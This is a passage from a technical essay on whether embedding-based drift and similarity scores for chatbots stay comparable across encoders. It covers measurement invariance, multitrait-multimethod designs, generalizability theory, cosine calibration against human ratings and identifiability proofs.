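$$\text{score}_A=0.10+0.20\times\text{drift}\qquad\qquad \text{score}_B=0.30+0.20\times\text{drift}$$

If a conversation goes from a drift of 0.5 to 1.5, its score rises by 0.20 under either encoder, because the loadings are equal. The intercepts differ, so the levels don't match. Metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. An alarm set at 0.45 then behaves very differently under the two encoders:

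| Drift | Score under A | Score under B | Alarm at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | B only |
| 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B only |
| 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Both |

A team that switched from A to B would have to raise its threshold to 0.65 to keep the alarm going off at the same point. If it switched to an encoder with a loading of 0.10, changes in score would no longer be comparable with earlier ones either, because every chatbot would seem to drift half as fast.

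A gap like the one between A and B occurs in practice. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) used two encoders, MPNet and BGE, to measure the similarity between patient descriptions that different language models wrote for the same persona. Similarities were higher under BGE, but the three prompting methods ranked in the same order under both encoders, with similar effect sizes.

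Suppose a single encoder, with a loading of 0.20, scores two AI systems, and for some reason unrelated to drift the intercept is 0.25 for system P and 0.10 for system Q. If both drift by 1, P scores 0.45 and Q scores 0.30, so P looks worse although they drifted equally. If P drifts by only 0.5, it scores 0.35 and still looks worse than Q, which drifted twice as far. Rescoring with another encoder might not expose the error, because that encoder could also favour Q.

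### How a group can get a different intercept

Text length can shift an intercept. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a finding about two political forums on Reddit. Liu had earlier measured how alike each group's comments were by calculating the average cosine similarity between them each month. After December 2022, the similarity of conservatives' comments appeared to rise by 0.0081 relative to its earlier trend. But their comments had also shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking.

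To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each one off after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Under the original encoder, DeBERTa-v3, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase is about eight times the reported effect, even though the comments were the same. They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. The replacements preserved only length, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

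By contrast, answers on two technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, got longer after ChatGPT appeared. Their measured similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations, but random answers of matching length produced a slightly larger rise. These texts all came from public forums, but a drift score for chatbots could also pick up differences in length, because chatbots vary in how much they write and the same chatbot may write shorter answers later in a conversation.

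In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) treats measurement invariance as a formal requirement for interpreting a difference in average scores as a difference in the construct. For comparisons between AI models or versions of a model, Lin writes more cautiously in the checklist that researchers may need to establish invariance. The Reddit case supports the stricter position, at least for embedding scores. The original result had survived several statistical designs, but all of them used the same series of similarities.

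### Scoring the same texts with every encoder

No published study appears to have run the full invariance sequence with encoders as the groups, but psychologists already have a suitable design. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) apply it to about 710 children in Spain in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*. Each child's mother, father and teacher filled in the same questionnaire about symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A study of AI scores would use encoders in place of these raters.

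An ordinary multi-group model assumes that the groups are separate samples. Three ratings of one child violate this assumption, and so do three encoders' scores for one text, since a text with an unusually high score under one encoder will probably have a high score under the others too. Geiser and colleagues therefore fit a single model in which each child is one case, each type of rater has its own factor with several indicators, and the factors can correlate. They then test the usual levels of invariance across the raters, up to equal error variances.

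For encoders, the model would be

$$y_{ipe}=\nu_{pe}+\lambda_{pe}\,\eta_{ie}+\varepsilon_{ipe}$$

where i is the text, p the indicator and e the encoder. The factor η for encoder A is whatever A's indicators have in common. Its correlation with the factor for encoder B, which the model corrects for random error, shows whether the two encoders measure the same thing. If that correlation is well below 1, equal loadings and intercepts would not make the encoders interchangeable.

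Encoders are easier to compare than parents and teachers. Parents mostly see a child at home and teachers see the child at school, so a difference in their average ratings may be partly real. Two encoders get exactly the same words. A text has drifted as far as it has drifted, whichever encoder scores it, so the construct's mean must be the same for all encoders. If we set that mean to 0 for the texts in the study, the average score on each indicator equals its intercept, and

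$$\text{mean}_{pB}-\text{mean}_{pA}=\nu_{pB}-\nu_{pA}$$

Any difference in average scores is therefore an effect of the instrument. In a comparison of countries, a bias that raises every item can't be distinguished from a real difference in attitudes, but here the bias is visible because no real difference is possible.

The same reasoning helps with the proportional loadings that Klößner and Klopp studied, which are undetectable when the construct's variance may differ between groups. Drift varies by the same amount in the same set of texts, so a third encoder, C, can reveal the ratio of two loadings:

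$$\frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(y_B,\,y_C)}{\operatorname{cov}(y_A,\,y_C)}$$

This works if the encoders share nothing except the construct, which is a big assumption.

How researchers picked the encoders also matters. Geiser and colleagues distinguish interchangeable methods, which are random draws from a set of equivalent ones, from structurally different methods, such as ratings by mothers and by teachers. For interchangeable methods, *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* describes a model with a factor for the trait and a separate, uncorrelated factor for each method. Two sizes of the same encoder might be interchangeable. An open encoder and a commercial one from another company probably aren't, and failing the invariance test would be evidence that they aren't. In that case it makes more sense to choose one method as a reference and estimate how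 much of each encoder's variance is shared with it. Human ratings could be the reference, even if they are on a different scale from the scores.

When the groups are AI systems, this advantage disappears. Each system writes its own texts, and nobody knows beforehand whether the systems drifted equally. Suppose P's intercept is 0.15 higher than Q's on every indicator, and all the loadings are 0.20. The test of scalar invariance would pass, and the intercept difference would appear as P drifting 0.75 units more than Q. Researchers can recover some of the advantage by holding content fixed across groups, as Liu and Shu did when they shortened the same comments. To compare languages, they could score careful translations of the same texts, though no translation is a perfect match.

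### Finding indicators

Most drift and grounding scores are a single number, so each encoder supplies only one mean and one variance. That isn't enough to fit this model, which requires separate estimates of the intercept, the loading, the construct's variance and the error variance. Lin calls single-item measures psychometrically indefensible for complex psychological phenomena.

Researchers who have one score and at least four encoders can still fit a one-factor model with the encoders as indicators, and test whether their loadings and intercepts are equal. This check is useful, but anything that affects all the encoders' scores, including text length, then counts as part of the construct. The error term also combines each encoder's lasting quirks with random noise.

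Indicators created by applying different formulas to the same text can share errors. For example, the current answer's distances from the first answer, from the instructions and from the average of the opening turns all use the current answer's embedding, so anything odd about that embedding affects all three. In the worked example, let drift have a variance of 1. Two indicators with loadings of 0.20 then have a covariance of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. If a shared error adds 0.02, a model that assumes unrelated errors will attribute all 0.06 to drift and estimate the loadings at about 0.24. The estimate for another encoder without the shared error would be the correct 0.20, so the encoders would seem to respond differently to drift even though their true loadings are the same.

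Separate pieces of text make better indicators. Luo and Laban's method of asking a simulated character about its concerns, emotions and motivations could supply one indicator per question, with each answer embedded separately. A fourth question would make the configural model testable. Answers about emotions might still have their own pattern under every encoder, just as parents and teachers may agree more closely about a child's sadness than about the child's depression as a whole. Geiser and colleagues allow for this by adding a factor for each indicator except one.

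Cosine distance causes another problem because it doesn't change evenly with the angle. It rises by 0.015 when an answer's embedding turns from 0 to 10 degrees away from the reference, but by 0.174 when it turns from 80 to 90 degrees away. A factor model fits a straight line to this curve, so the loading depends on where the texts fall along it. Two chatbots with different average drift could therefore get different loadings from the same encoder, which is close to what Welzel and his co-authors said about countries near the end of a rating scale. Encoders with crowded embeddings, whose measured baselines come up in the next section, would also get smaller loadings for the same turn. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that many automatic scores were skewed and normalised them before analysis. They suggest a factor model for ordered categories when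 scores are skewed. Either step helps with the shape of the scores, but the result then applies to the transformed score, not the raw score that triggers an alarm.

Turns from one conversation also resemble each other, so they are not independent observations. Suppose a study has 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and the scores of two turns from the same conversation correlate at 0.3. For estimating an average, the 2,000 turns are worth only about

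$$\frac{2000}{1+(20-1)\times 0.3}\approx 299$$

independent ones. A chi-square test that counts all 2,000 will reject invariance too often. Lin recommends averaging within each session, or modelling the sessions explicitly. This also limits comparisons between AI systems. With fewer than about five independent models, Lin advises treating the results as essentially descriptive, however many answers each model gave.

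Liu and Shu show that dependence between months can produce false positives even with standard errors meant to allow for it. In simulated monthly data with no change in length and no real effect, their test still found a significant break in 10–15% of runs, two to three times as often as it should.

The hardest problem is that encoders can agree and all be wrong. Developers train many of them on similar data, so they may react to the same irrelevant features. Liu and Shu tested one such feature, comment length, by building artificial months from one pool of 8,000 long comments, cut to the lengths observed in each group and month. Content therefore differed between groups and months only through sampling. The table compares the difference between the political groups in the real data with the difference that length alone produced.

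| Encoder | Observed difference | Difference from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.0089 | 0.0069 |
| BGE | 0.0151 | 0.0144 |
| mpnet | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |

The difference was in the same direction under all three encoders, although it was statistically significant only under DeBERTa. A reader could have taken this agreement as support for the finding, but length explained most or all of the difference under each encoder. An invariance test would not solve this problem. If length affected all the encoders equally, they would pass with equal loadings and intercepts, but the factor would combine drift and length.

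### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to separate the effect of a trait on test scores from the effect of the method used to measure it. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across methods, and more strongly than scores for different traits do, even when those come from the same method. If scores for different traits from the same method correlate more strongly, the method is probably responsible.

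Xiao and colleagues built such a matrix for ratings of machine-written summaries, with three experts as the methods and four qualities as the traits. These are the rank correlations for two of the experts and two of the qualities, with each rating's reliability in brackets:

| | Coherence, expert 1 | Coherence, expert 2 | Relevance, expert 1 | Relevance, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | (0.96) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
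| Coherence, expert 2 | | (0.98) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Relevance, expert 1 | | | (0.92) | 0.79 |
| Relevance, expert 2 | | | | (0.98) |

The two experts' ratings correlate at 0.79 for both coherence and relevance. But expert 1's relevance ratings correlate almost as strongly with expert 2's coherence ratings, at 0.74. One rater's habits can't explain this correlation between different raters. Either good summaries tend to have both qualities, or the experts have trouble telling them apart.

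The same study found a worse pattern in G-Eval, which uses a language model as the rater. G-Eval's scores for different qualities often correlated above 0.70, and often more strongly than scores for the same quality across methods. With GPT-4 as the rater, its coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with both fluency and relevance, which makes it hard to defend as a measure of coherence.

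For embedding scores, the traits could be drift, grounding and coherence, and the methods could be encoders. The encoder likely affects the scores, given how similar the drift and coherence formulas are.

 

A factor model can estimate the size of the mark. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the common version, which for one score is

$$y=\tau+\lambda_T\,T+\lambda_M\,M+e$$

where T is the trait, M is the method and τ is the intercept. Suppose all the variables have a variance of 1, a drift score has a trait loading of 0.8, and its encoder has a method loading of 0.5. Then 64% of the score's variance comes from drift, 25% from the encoder's own way of scoring texts, and 11% from error.

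The method needs instruments that really differ. Two encoders from the same family are more like two questionnaires by the same author than like a questionnaire and an interview, so the methods should include human ratings if possible. The classic matrix also contains only correlations. In the worked example, encoders A and B correlate perfectly and would pass, even though their alarms trigger at drift levels one unit apart. For this reason, Geiser and colleagues add means and several indicators per trait and method.

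### Variance components and the intraclass correlation

Generalizability theory needs only one score from each encoder for each text. It splits the variance of the scores into parts with different sources. For text t and encoder e,

$$X_{te}=\mu+a_t+b_e+c_{te}$$

where μ is the overall average, a is how much higher or lower the text scores in general, b is how much higher or lower the encoder scores in general, and c is what remains, including any tendency of this encoder to score this text unusually. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls the thing under study the object of measurement and the features of the instrument its facets. Here the texts are the object and the encoder is a facet.

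With n encoders, researchers can calculate two coefficients from the variances:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a+\sigma^2_c/n}\qquad\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a+(\sigma^2_b+\sigma^2_c)/n}$$

G measures how consistently the encoders rank texts, and Φ measures how well they agree on the scores themselves. In the worked example with a drift variance of 1, σ²_a is 0.04, σ²_b is 0.02 and σ²_c is 0. For a single encoder, G is 1 and Φ is 0.67. A ranking needs a high G, and an alarm with a fixed threshold needs a high Φ.

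The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, ICC(2,1), equals Φ for one encoder, and ICC(2,k) equals Φ for the average of k encoders. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend the ICC over the ordinary correlation because the ICC drops when one encoder's scores are all higher than another's. They tested it on a score for gratitude in 2,000 online comments. Two encoders, two ways of pooling and two ways of cleaning the text gave eight variants of the score. ICC(2,1) was 0.85 and ICC(2,k) was 0.98. By the rule of thumb they cite, 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent.

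The higher figure is for an average of all eight variants, so it is little guide to any one encoder. The test was also easy, because the encoders were two sizes of the same model, all-MiniLM. In a separate check, the words and topics of the comments accounted for 78% of the variance in a gratitude score. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because people usually express gratitude with a few standard words, but the same result would be alarming for most constructs.

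An intraclass correlation also depends on how varied the texts are. If drift in the worked example had a variance of 4, σ²_a would be 0.16 and Φ would rise from 0.67 to 0.89. The encoders would still differ by 0.20 on every text, so the alarm would be just as wrong. Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore check the gap between encoders in score units as well as the coefficient.

Studies of language models as raters show why the choice of facets matters. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge's scores never changed between runs, which gave a reliability coefficient of 1.000 and would have done so however bad the judge was. An encoder that always returns the same vector for a given text would get the same coefficient. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) had language models rate how appropriate second-language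 learners' responses were. Repeated runs agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but generalizability was only 0.74 once prompts and models counted as sources of error. The largest error came from models disagreeing about particular responses. Spreading the ratings over several models and prompts helped most, while adding runs helped least.

Averaging over encoders follows the same logic. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) averages over six encoders to get a consensus score. Averaging reduces errors specific to one encoder but leaves errors that all of them share. Kishore also warns of bias shared across models.

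Researchers can add more facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) crosses people, tasks and raters, which gives seven variance components. A study of drift could cross AI systems, prompts and encoders in the same way. The system-by-encoder component would show how much the ranking of systems depends on the encoder. But if every encoder gave system P the same unfair intercept, that bias would count as a real difference between systems.

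Estimating variance components is easier than running a full invariance test and would be a sensible start for many teams, but it is less informative about causes. If one encoder has half the loading of another, the difference goes into c, together with real disagreements about which texts drifted more. Rescaling would fix the unequal loadings but not the disagreements. The estimates are also poor when a facet has only two or three levels, which is common with encoders.

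### *Coordinates of Capability*

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, combine the multitrait-multimethod idea with geometry. They turn each output of a language model into a point in space with a function φ, which can be an encoder, and define nine metrics on the points. They then sort the metrics into three dimensions, which they describe as orthogonal: instability, position and coverage. The framework rests on the equation

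$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=\Delta_{\text{trait}}+\Delta_{\text{method}}+\epsilon$$

in which an observed movement is the sum of a real trait, an effect of the method and random error. The methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and longer conversations. Encoders are not among them, so the framework doesn't test whether the choice of encoder matters. The paper acknowledges the problem in its limitations, where it says that a poor embedding model would mix its own errors with the instability of the language model.

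Three of the metrics show how the equations work. Paraphrase instability is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre when the same question comes in V different wordings. The drift score is the distance between the first and last answers in a conversation. Linguistic divergence is the average distance between the centres for different languages, divided by paraphrase instability in a baseline language:

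$$\text{PIS}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|o_v-\bar o\|\qquad \text{DS}=\|o_T-o_0\|\qquad \text{LDS}=\frac{\text{mean distance between languages}}{\text{PIS}}$$

Some of these choices would make scores more comparable across encoders. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes cosines, as in the toy example with three numbers, but leaves straight-line distances unchanged. An encoder that doubled every distance would double the drift score but not change linguistic divergence, because the numerator and denominator of that ratio would both double.

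The framework also sets a condition on φ called Lipschitz continuity. For any two texts there must be a constant K such that

$$d\big(\varphi(s_1),\varphi(s_2)\big)\le K\cdot d_S(s_1,s_2)$$

where d_S is the distance in meaning. In words, a small change in meaning must not cause a large jump in the embedding. This is reasonable, but it is much weaker than invariance. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would satisfy it perfectly. Two encoders could satisfy it with very different values of K, and so have different units.

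The condition is also hard to check because it needs a measure of meaning that doesn't come from the encoder, and the paper doesn't supply one. If paraphrases count as identical in meaning, any encoder that gives them different vectors fails. If any two different texts count as at least slightly different in meaning, then any finite set of texts has a K that works. The paper rules out code and arithmetic because changing a plus to a minus completely changes the result but barely changes the text. Adding "not" to an ordinary sentence does much the same, so the line between suitable and unsuitable texts is less clear than the paper suggests.

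No data support the claim that the three dimensions are orthogonal. The paper reports no measurements of its own, and its matrix of traits and methods contains the names of metrics instead of the correlations a psychologist would expect. Of the nine metrics, five belong to instability, two to position and one to coverage, and the ninth measures the stability of an AI judge. One metric is too few to establish coverage as a dimension. The width of a model's range of outputs also appears under position in one table and beside coverage in a later one.

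There are reasons to expect the dimensions to correlate. If an encoder spread all the points twice as far apart, paraphrase instability and output width would both double, although they belong to different dimensions. Linguistic divergence has paraphrase instability in its denominator, so two metrics of the same dimension can easily move in opposite directions. The paper cites earlier work that found a correlation of −0.41 between political slant and the coverage of different viewpoints. It says that traits can be structurally orthogonal even if they correlate in a particular population, but without a further definition of "structurally orthogonal", it is unclear what result would count against the claim.

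Researchers could test whether the dimensions are correlated by computing the metrics for many language models, with at least a few metrics per dimension, and comparing two factor models, one that requires the dimensions to be uncorrelated and one that lets them correlate. They would need to repeat this with several encoders, because the spread of one encoder's embeddings could create a correlation between dimensions that has nothing to do with the language models.

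## What studies of embedding geometry show about the scale of similarity scores

The invented encoders A and B gave scores 0.20 apart for the same conversation. Scores from real encoders often differ by more, and much of the difference comes from how each encoder arranges its embeddings.

### Why unrelated texts do not score zero

If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0. With 768 numbers per embedding, the typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√768, or 0.04. Some encoders come near this and others are nowhere close. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine of random pairs of texts under 19 encoders, including these five:

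| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 |
| E5-large | 0.696 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 |

A simple model shows how anisotropy produces these baselines. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of two parts at right angles: a part that all texts share, and a part specific to the text. Write b for the squared length of the shared part, and r for the cosine between the specific parts of two texts. Then

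$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=b+(1-b)\,r$$

Unrelated texts have an r near 0, so their cosine is about b. The equation has the same form as the factor model, with b as the intercept and 1 − b as the loading. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the cosine falls by 0.49 under all-mpnet-base but only by 0.15 under E5-large.

A coherence score averages cosines directly, so both its intercept and its loading depend on b. A drift score is 1 minus the cosine, which equals (1 − b)(1 − r). An answer that repeats the reference word for word scores 0 under every encoder, so if we take 1 − r as the true drift, the intercepts are all 0 and only the loadings differ. In this model, changing the encoder breaks metric invariance.

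The model assumes that r is the same under every encoder, which is only roughly true.

### Calibrating cosine against human ratings

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders with human judgment. The data came from the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5, which Tacheny rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To measure calibration error, Tacheny sorted the pairs into ten bins by score, took the gap between the average score and the average human rating in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more pairs. These are the results on the 1,379 test pairs:

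| Encoder | Rank correlation with ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Error before calibration | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 0.042 | 0.038–0.039 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 0.087 | 0.014–0.018 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 0.084 | 0.024–0.026 |
| BGE-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 0.220 | 0.022–0.025 |
| E5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 0.354 | 0.013–0.017 |
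| GTE-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 0.359 | 0.021–0.022 |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher. E5-base ranked the pairs best of the six encoders, but its raw values were among the furthest from the human scale. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged a human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another.

To calibrate an encoder, Tacheny first computed its cosines for a separate set of 5,749 rated pairs. The next step was to find the increasing function g that minimised the squared differences between g(cosine) and the human ratings. Anyone can then apply g to a new cosine without recomputing an embedding. The simplest of the three functions tested was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

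$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+c)}}$$

The sigmoid's slope a stretches an encoder's narrow band of scores, and its offset c moves the middle of the band, so fitting them is much like correcting a loading and an intercept. The second function, beta calibration, has a third parameter that lets the curve rise at different rates near its two ends. The third, isotonic regression, is a step function that never decreases. All three gave nearly the same results, except that the sigmoid scored the most similar pairs too low. None of its scores reached 0.9, so an alarm or filter with that threshold would never accept a pair.

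Calibration also reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. A threshold of 0.8 selected truly similar pairs 29.0% to 73.4% of the time before calibration, depending on the encoder, and 78.9% to 85.9% of the time afterwards. Before calibration, the gaps were largest for pairs that people found unrelated, at 0.332, and smallest for near-paraphrases, at 0.080. This fits the simple model, in which b matters most when r is near 0 and not at all when r is 1.

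A gap remains after calibration because an increasing function can correct the level of an encoder's scores but can't change their order. Suppose one encoder gives pairs P and Q cosines of 0.60 and 0.70, while another gives them 0.90 and 0.85. Whatever increasing functions we apply, P stays below Q under the first encoder and above it under the second, so the two encoders' scores can't match on both pairs. In Tacheny's comparisons, two encoders ordered pairs differently in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the encoders.

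The calibration functions did not give correct values on two other datasets, whose raters judged how related sentences were instead of how similar. On one of them, SICK-R, calibration raised all-mpnet's error from 0.041 to about 0.11. The encoders' scores still stayed close to each other, with average gaps of 0.074 to 0.085 across both datasets. A team might therefore be able to replace its encoder using ratings from another source, but to interpret a score of 0.8 it needs ratings of the property it cares about.

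Making the same score predict the same human rating under every encoder differs from scalar invariance, and Sočan's work on individual scores shows that one can hold without the other when measurements differ in reliability. The difference is probably small here, because the six encoders correlated with the ratings about equally well. A bigger concern is that nearly all the test texts were single sentences, and Liu and Shu's results on length give some reason to doubt that the same functions would suit a chatbot's long answers.

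### Other distance measures

Calibration doesn't change the order of pairs, so a team that wants a better order has to change the encoder or the way it compares embeddings. Parupudi tested the second option with 19 similarity measures on 7 datasets. He classed an encoder as anisotropic, or crowded, if any one dimension held more than 1% of the variance of its embeddings, which is a narrower definition than having a high baseline. By this definition, nine encoders were crowded and ten were well spread.

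The two kinds of crowding affect cosine scores differently. A component that all texts share raises every cosine but can leave their ranking unchanged. A dominant dimension varies from text to text, and it can outweigh the rest because cosine adds up the products of matching dimensions. E5-large has a baseline of 0.696, but its variance counts as well spread. Its largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance, compared with 41% for GPT-2.

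On the STS Benchmark, cosine had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.857 for the well-spread encoders and 0.479 for the crowded ones. Replacing cosine with the best alternative measure did not raise the correlation for the well-spread encoders, but raised it by 0.087 for the crowded ones. Over all seven datasets, the average gains were 0.001 and 0.055. The most successful alternative compares the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings, so it makes no difference how far the largest number exceeds the rest. Measures that add up absolute differences also did well. Euclidean distance did not help, as expected, because for embeddings of length 1 its square is exactly 2 × (1 − cosine), so it ranks pairs by similarity in the same order as cosine.

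To test whether dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder's embeddings. On the crowded encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other measures shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse, so those directions must have held some useful information. These results are good evidence that dominant directions were the cause, although the top directions of a crowded encoder may also contain other information that affects similarity.

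For most drift and grounding scores, changing the distance measure is therefore unlikely to help. The sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6, which de Zarzà and colleagues used, is in the well-spread group. A team that averages the internal vectors of an ordinary language model has more to gain, but a better distance measure would raise its result by only 0.087, from 0.479 to 0.566, still far below 0.857. Neither Parupudi nor Tacheny tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the encoder in Rath's stability index.

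### Whether close embeddings hold the same information

A drift score treats distance between embeddings as a sign that something has changed. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested a related assumption with the language models BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. They used each model to build several embeddings of the same sentence, including the average of the vectors for its words and word parts, and the vector of a special marker at its start. They then trained simple classifiers on each kind of embedding, using a benchmark of 216 language tasks.

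With Electra and DeBERTa, the average and the marker vector were almost at right angles, yet classifiers performed about equally well with either. With RoBERTa, the two were close together, but their task results differed greatly. With Electra, a system trained to recognise sentence structure from one kind of embedding could also recognise it from the others. A classifier can weight each dimension separately, while cosine similarity does not reweight them, so information can be easy to extract without affecting the cosine much.

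This is a reason not to read a low cosine as lost information, but it does not directly test drift scores. The study compared different embeddings of one sentence, whereas a drift score compares embeddings of different texts made in the same way. Also, none of the four models was trained specifically to make cosine reflect meaning. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, found a much closer link in 25 recent embedding models. The overlap between the nearest neighbours of paired texts correlated with performance on the task at up to 0.97. Geometry seems to carry useful information in encoders built for comparison, at least about which texts are neighbours.

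### The non-identification argument

Even a well-calibrated cosine measures overall similarity, which depends on topic, length and style as well as the chatbot's persona. Li and colleagues argue that encoders trained without supervision can't be relied on to separate such factors, and they offer a proof.

Suppose a text depends on a construct c and a list of nuisance attributes z, such as topic and length. Put them together as h = (c, z), and assume that the components of h are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let G be the process that turns h into a text. Now rotate h to get h′ = Rh. The distribution of h looks the same from every direction, so h′ has exactly the same distribution. Define a second process, G′(x) = G(RᵀX) with X = x, which undoes the rotation before producing the text. Then

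$$G'(h')=G(R^{\top}Rh)=G(h)$$

Both accounts produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so a training method that only maximizes the probability of the observed texts provides no basis for choosing between them. If length is the only nuisance attribute and the rotation is 45 degrees, the first coordinate becomes (c − z)/√2, an equal mixture of the construct and length.

The proof is sound under its assumptions, but rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so every cosine stays the same. The result therefore undermines scores based on a single coordinate more than it undermines cosine scores, which use the whole embedding.

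Li and colleagues have a second argument that applies to cosine directly. Imagine a perfect encoder that stores the construct and the nuisance attributes in separate parts of each embedding. The cosine is still

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}$$

Suppose c stands for persona and has length 1, and z stands for topic and has length 3. If the chatbot's persona reverses completely while the topic stays the same, the cosine is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, a drift score of 0.2. If the persona stays the same and the user moves to an unrelated topic, the cosine is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1, a drift score of 0.9. The score would miss the real drift and flag the change of topic. Euclidean distance has the same problem, because its square is the sum of the squared differences in persona and topic. Any other encoder with the same relative lengths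 for persona and topic would produce the same errors, so the score could pass an invariance test.

Li and colleagues add that even if we could isolate the construct, we wouldn't know which function of it to use. Suppose the direction of c showed the kind of persona and its length showed how strongly the chatbot expressed it. If a persona became three times as strong, cosine similarity would stay the same, but Euclidean distance would change a lot. The right measure depends on whether we count a change in strength as drift. Parupudi found that the choice barely matters for well-spread encoders, but that finding concerns ratings of sentence similarity, so it doesn't settle the question.

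### How far the proof applies to encoders trained on pairs

The proof assumes normally distributed factors and unsupervised training. Most encoders used for similarity learn from pairs instead, such as paraphrases or questions and their answers. Contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones, so the choice of pairs gives the encoder information that the proof doesn't account for.

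Some ambiguity remains even then. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, a 2021 paper (*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021))

*Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) summarises a proof that, under certain assumptions, contrastive training recovers the hidden factors behind the data, up to a rotation or similar rigid change. The assumptions include that the factors are spread uniformly over their range and that the process turning them into data is reversible. A rotation does not change cosines, so the result supports using cosine scores when the assumptions hold.

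Whether training can separate individual factors depends on how the two members of a pair differ. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) shows that separation is possible in some cases but impossible when the differences are roughly Gaussian. *InfoNCE* (2024) shows that when some factors vary more within pairs than others, only factors that vary equally can still get mixed with each other.

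Other results allow larger differences between encoders. For one contrastive objective, *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) proves only that solutions are the same up to a linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (2023) describes a similar result for pairs chosen using labels. A linear classifier can compensate for this stretching, but cosine similarities and nearest neighbours can change.

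The training pairs also determine which nuisance attributes an encoder keeps. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies models that learn to give paired items matching embeddings. In its idealised setting, a model trained on two independent descriptions of the same scene drops everything the descriptions don't share, such as word choice. A model trained on two altered copies of one description can keep the word choice, because both copies have it.

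Training an encoder to match texts that say the same thing at different lengths would teach it to ignore length, which is usually what we want for drift scores. But if the matched texts differ in tone, the encoder would learn to ignore tone, and a persona drift score might then miss the changes it should measure.

Contrastive training also helps explain why encoders have different scales. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, derive the best possible score for a pair (x, y) in models that match images with text:

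$$\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tau}+\beta=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C$$

The fraction on the right is how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance. The temperature τ is a training setting, and β and C are constants. Solving for the cosine gives τ times the logarithm of this fraction, plus a constant, so τ acts as a loading and the constant as an intercept. If x and y become 100 times more likely to occur together, the cosine rises by 0.23 with a temperature of 0.05, but by only 0.046 with a temperature of 0.01, the value that Tacheny reports for E5. Real encoders only approximate this optimum, but this relation shows how two encoders could learn the same relationships and still need different thresholds.

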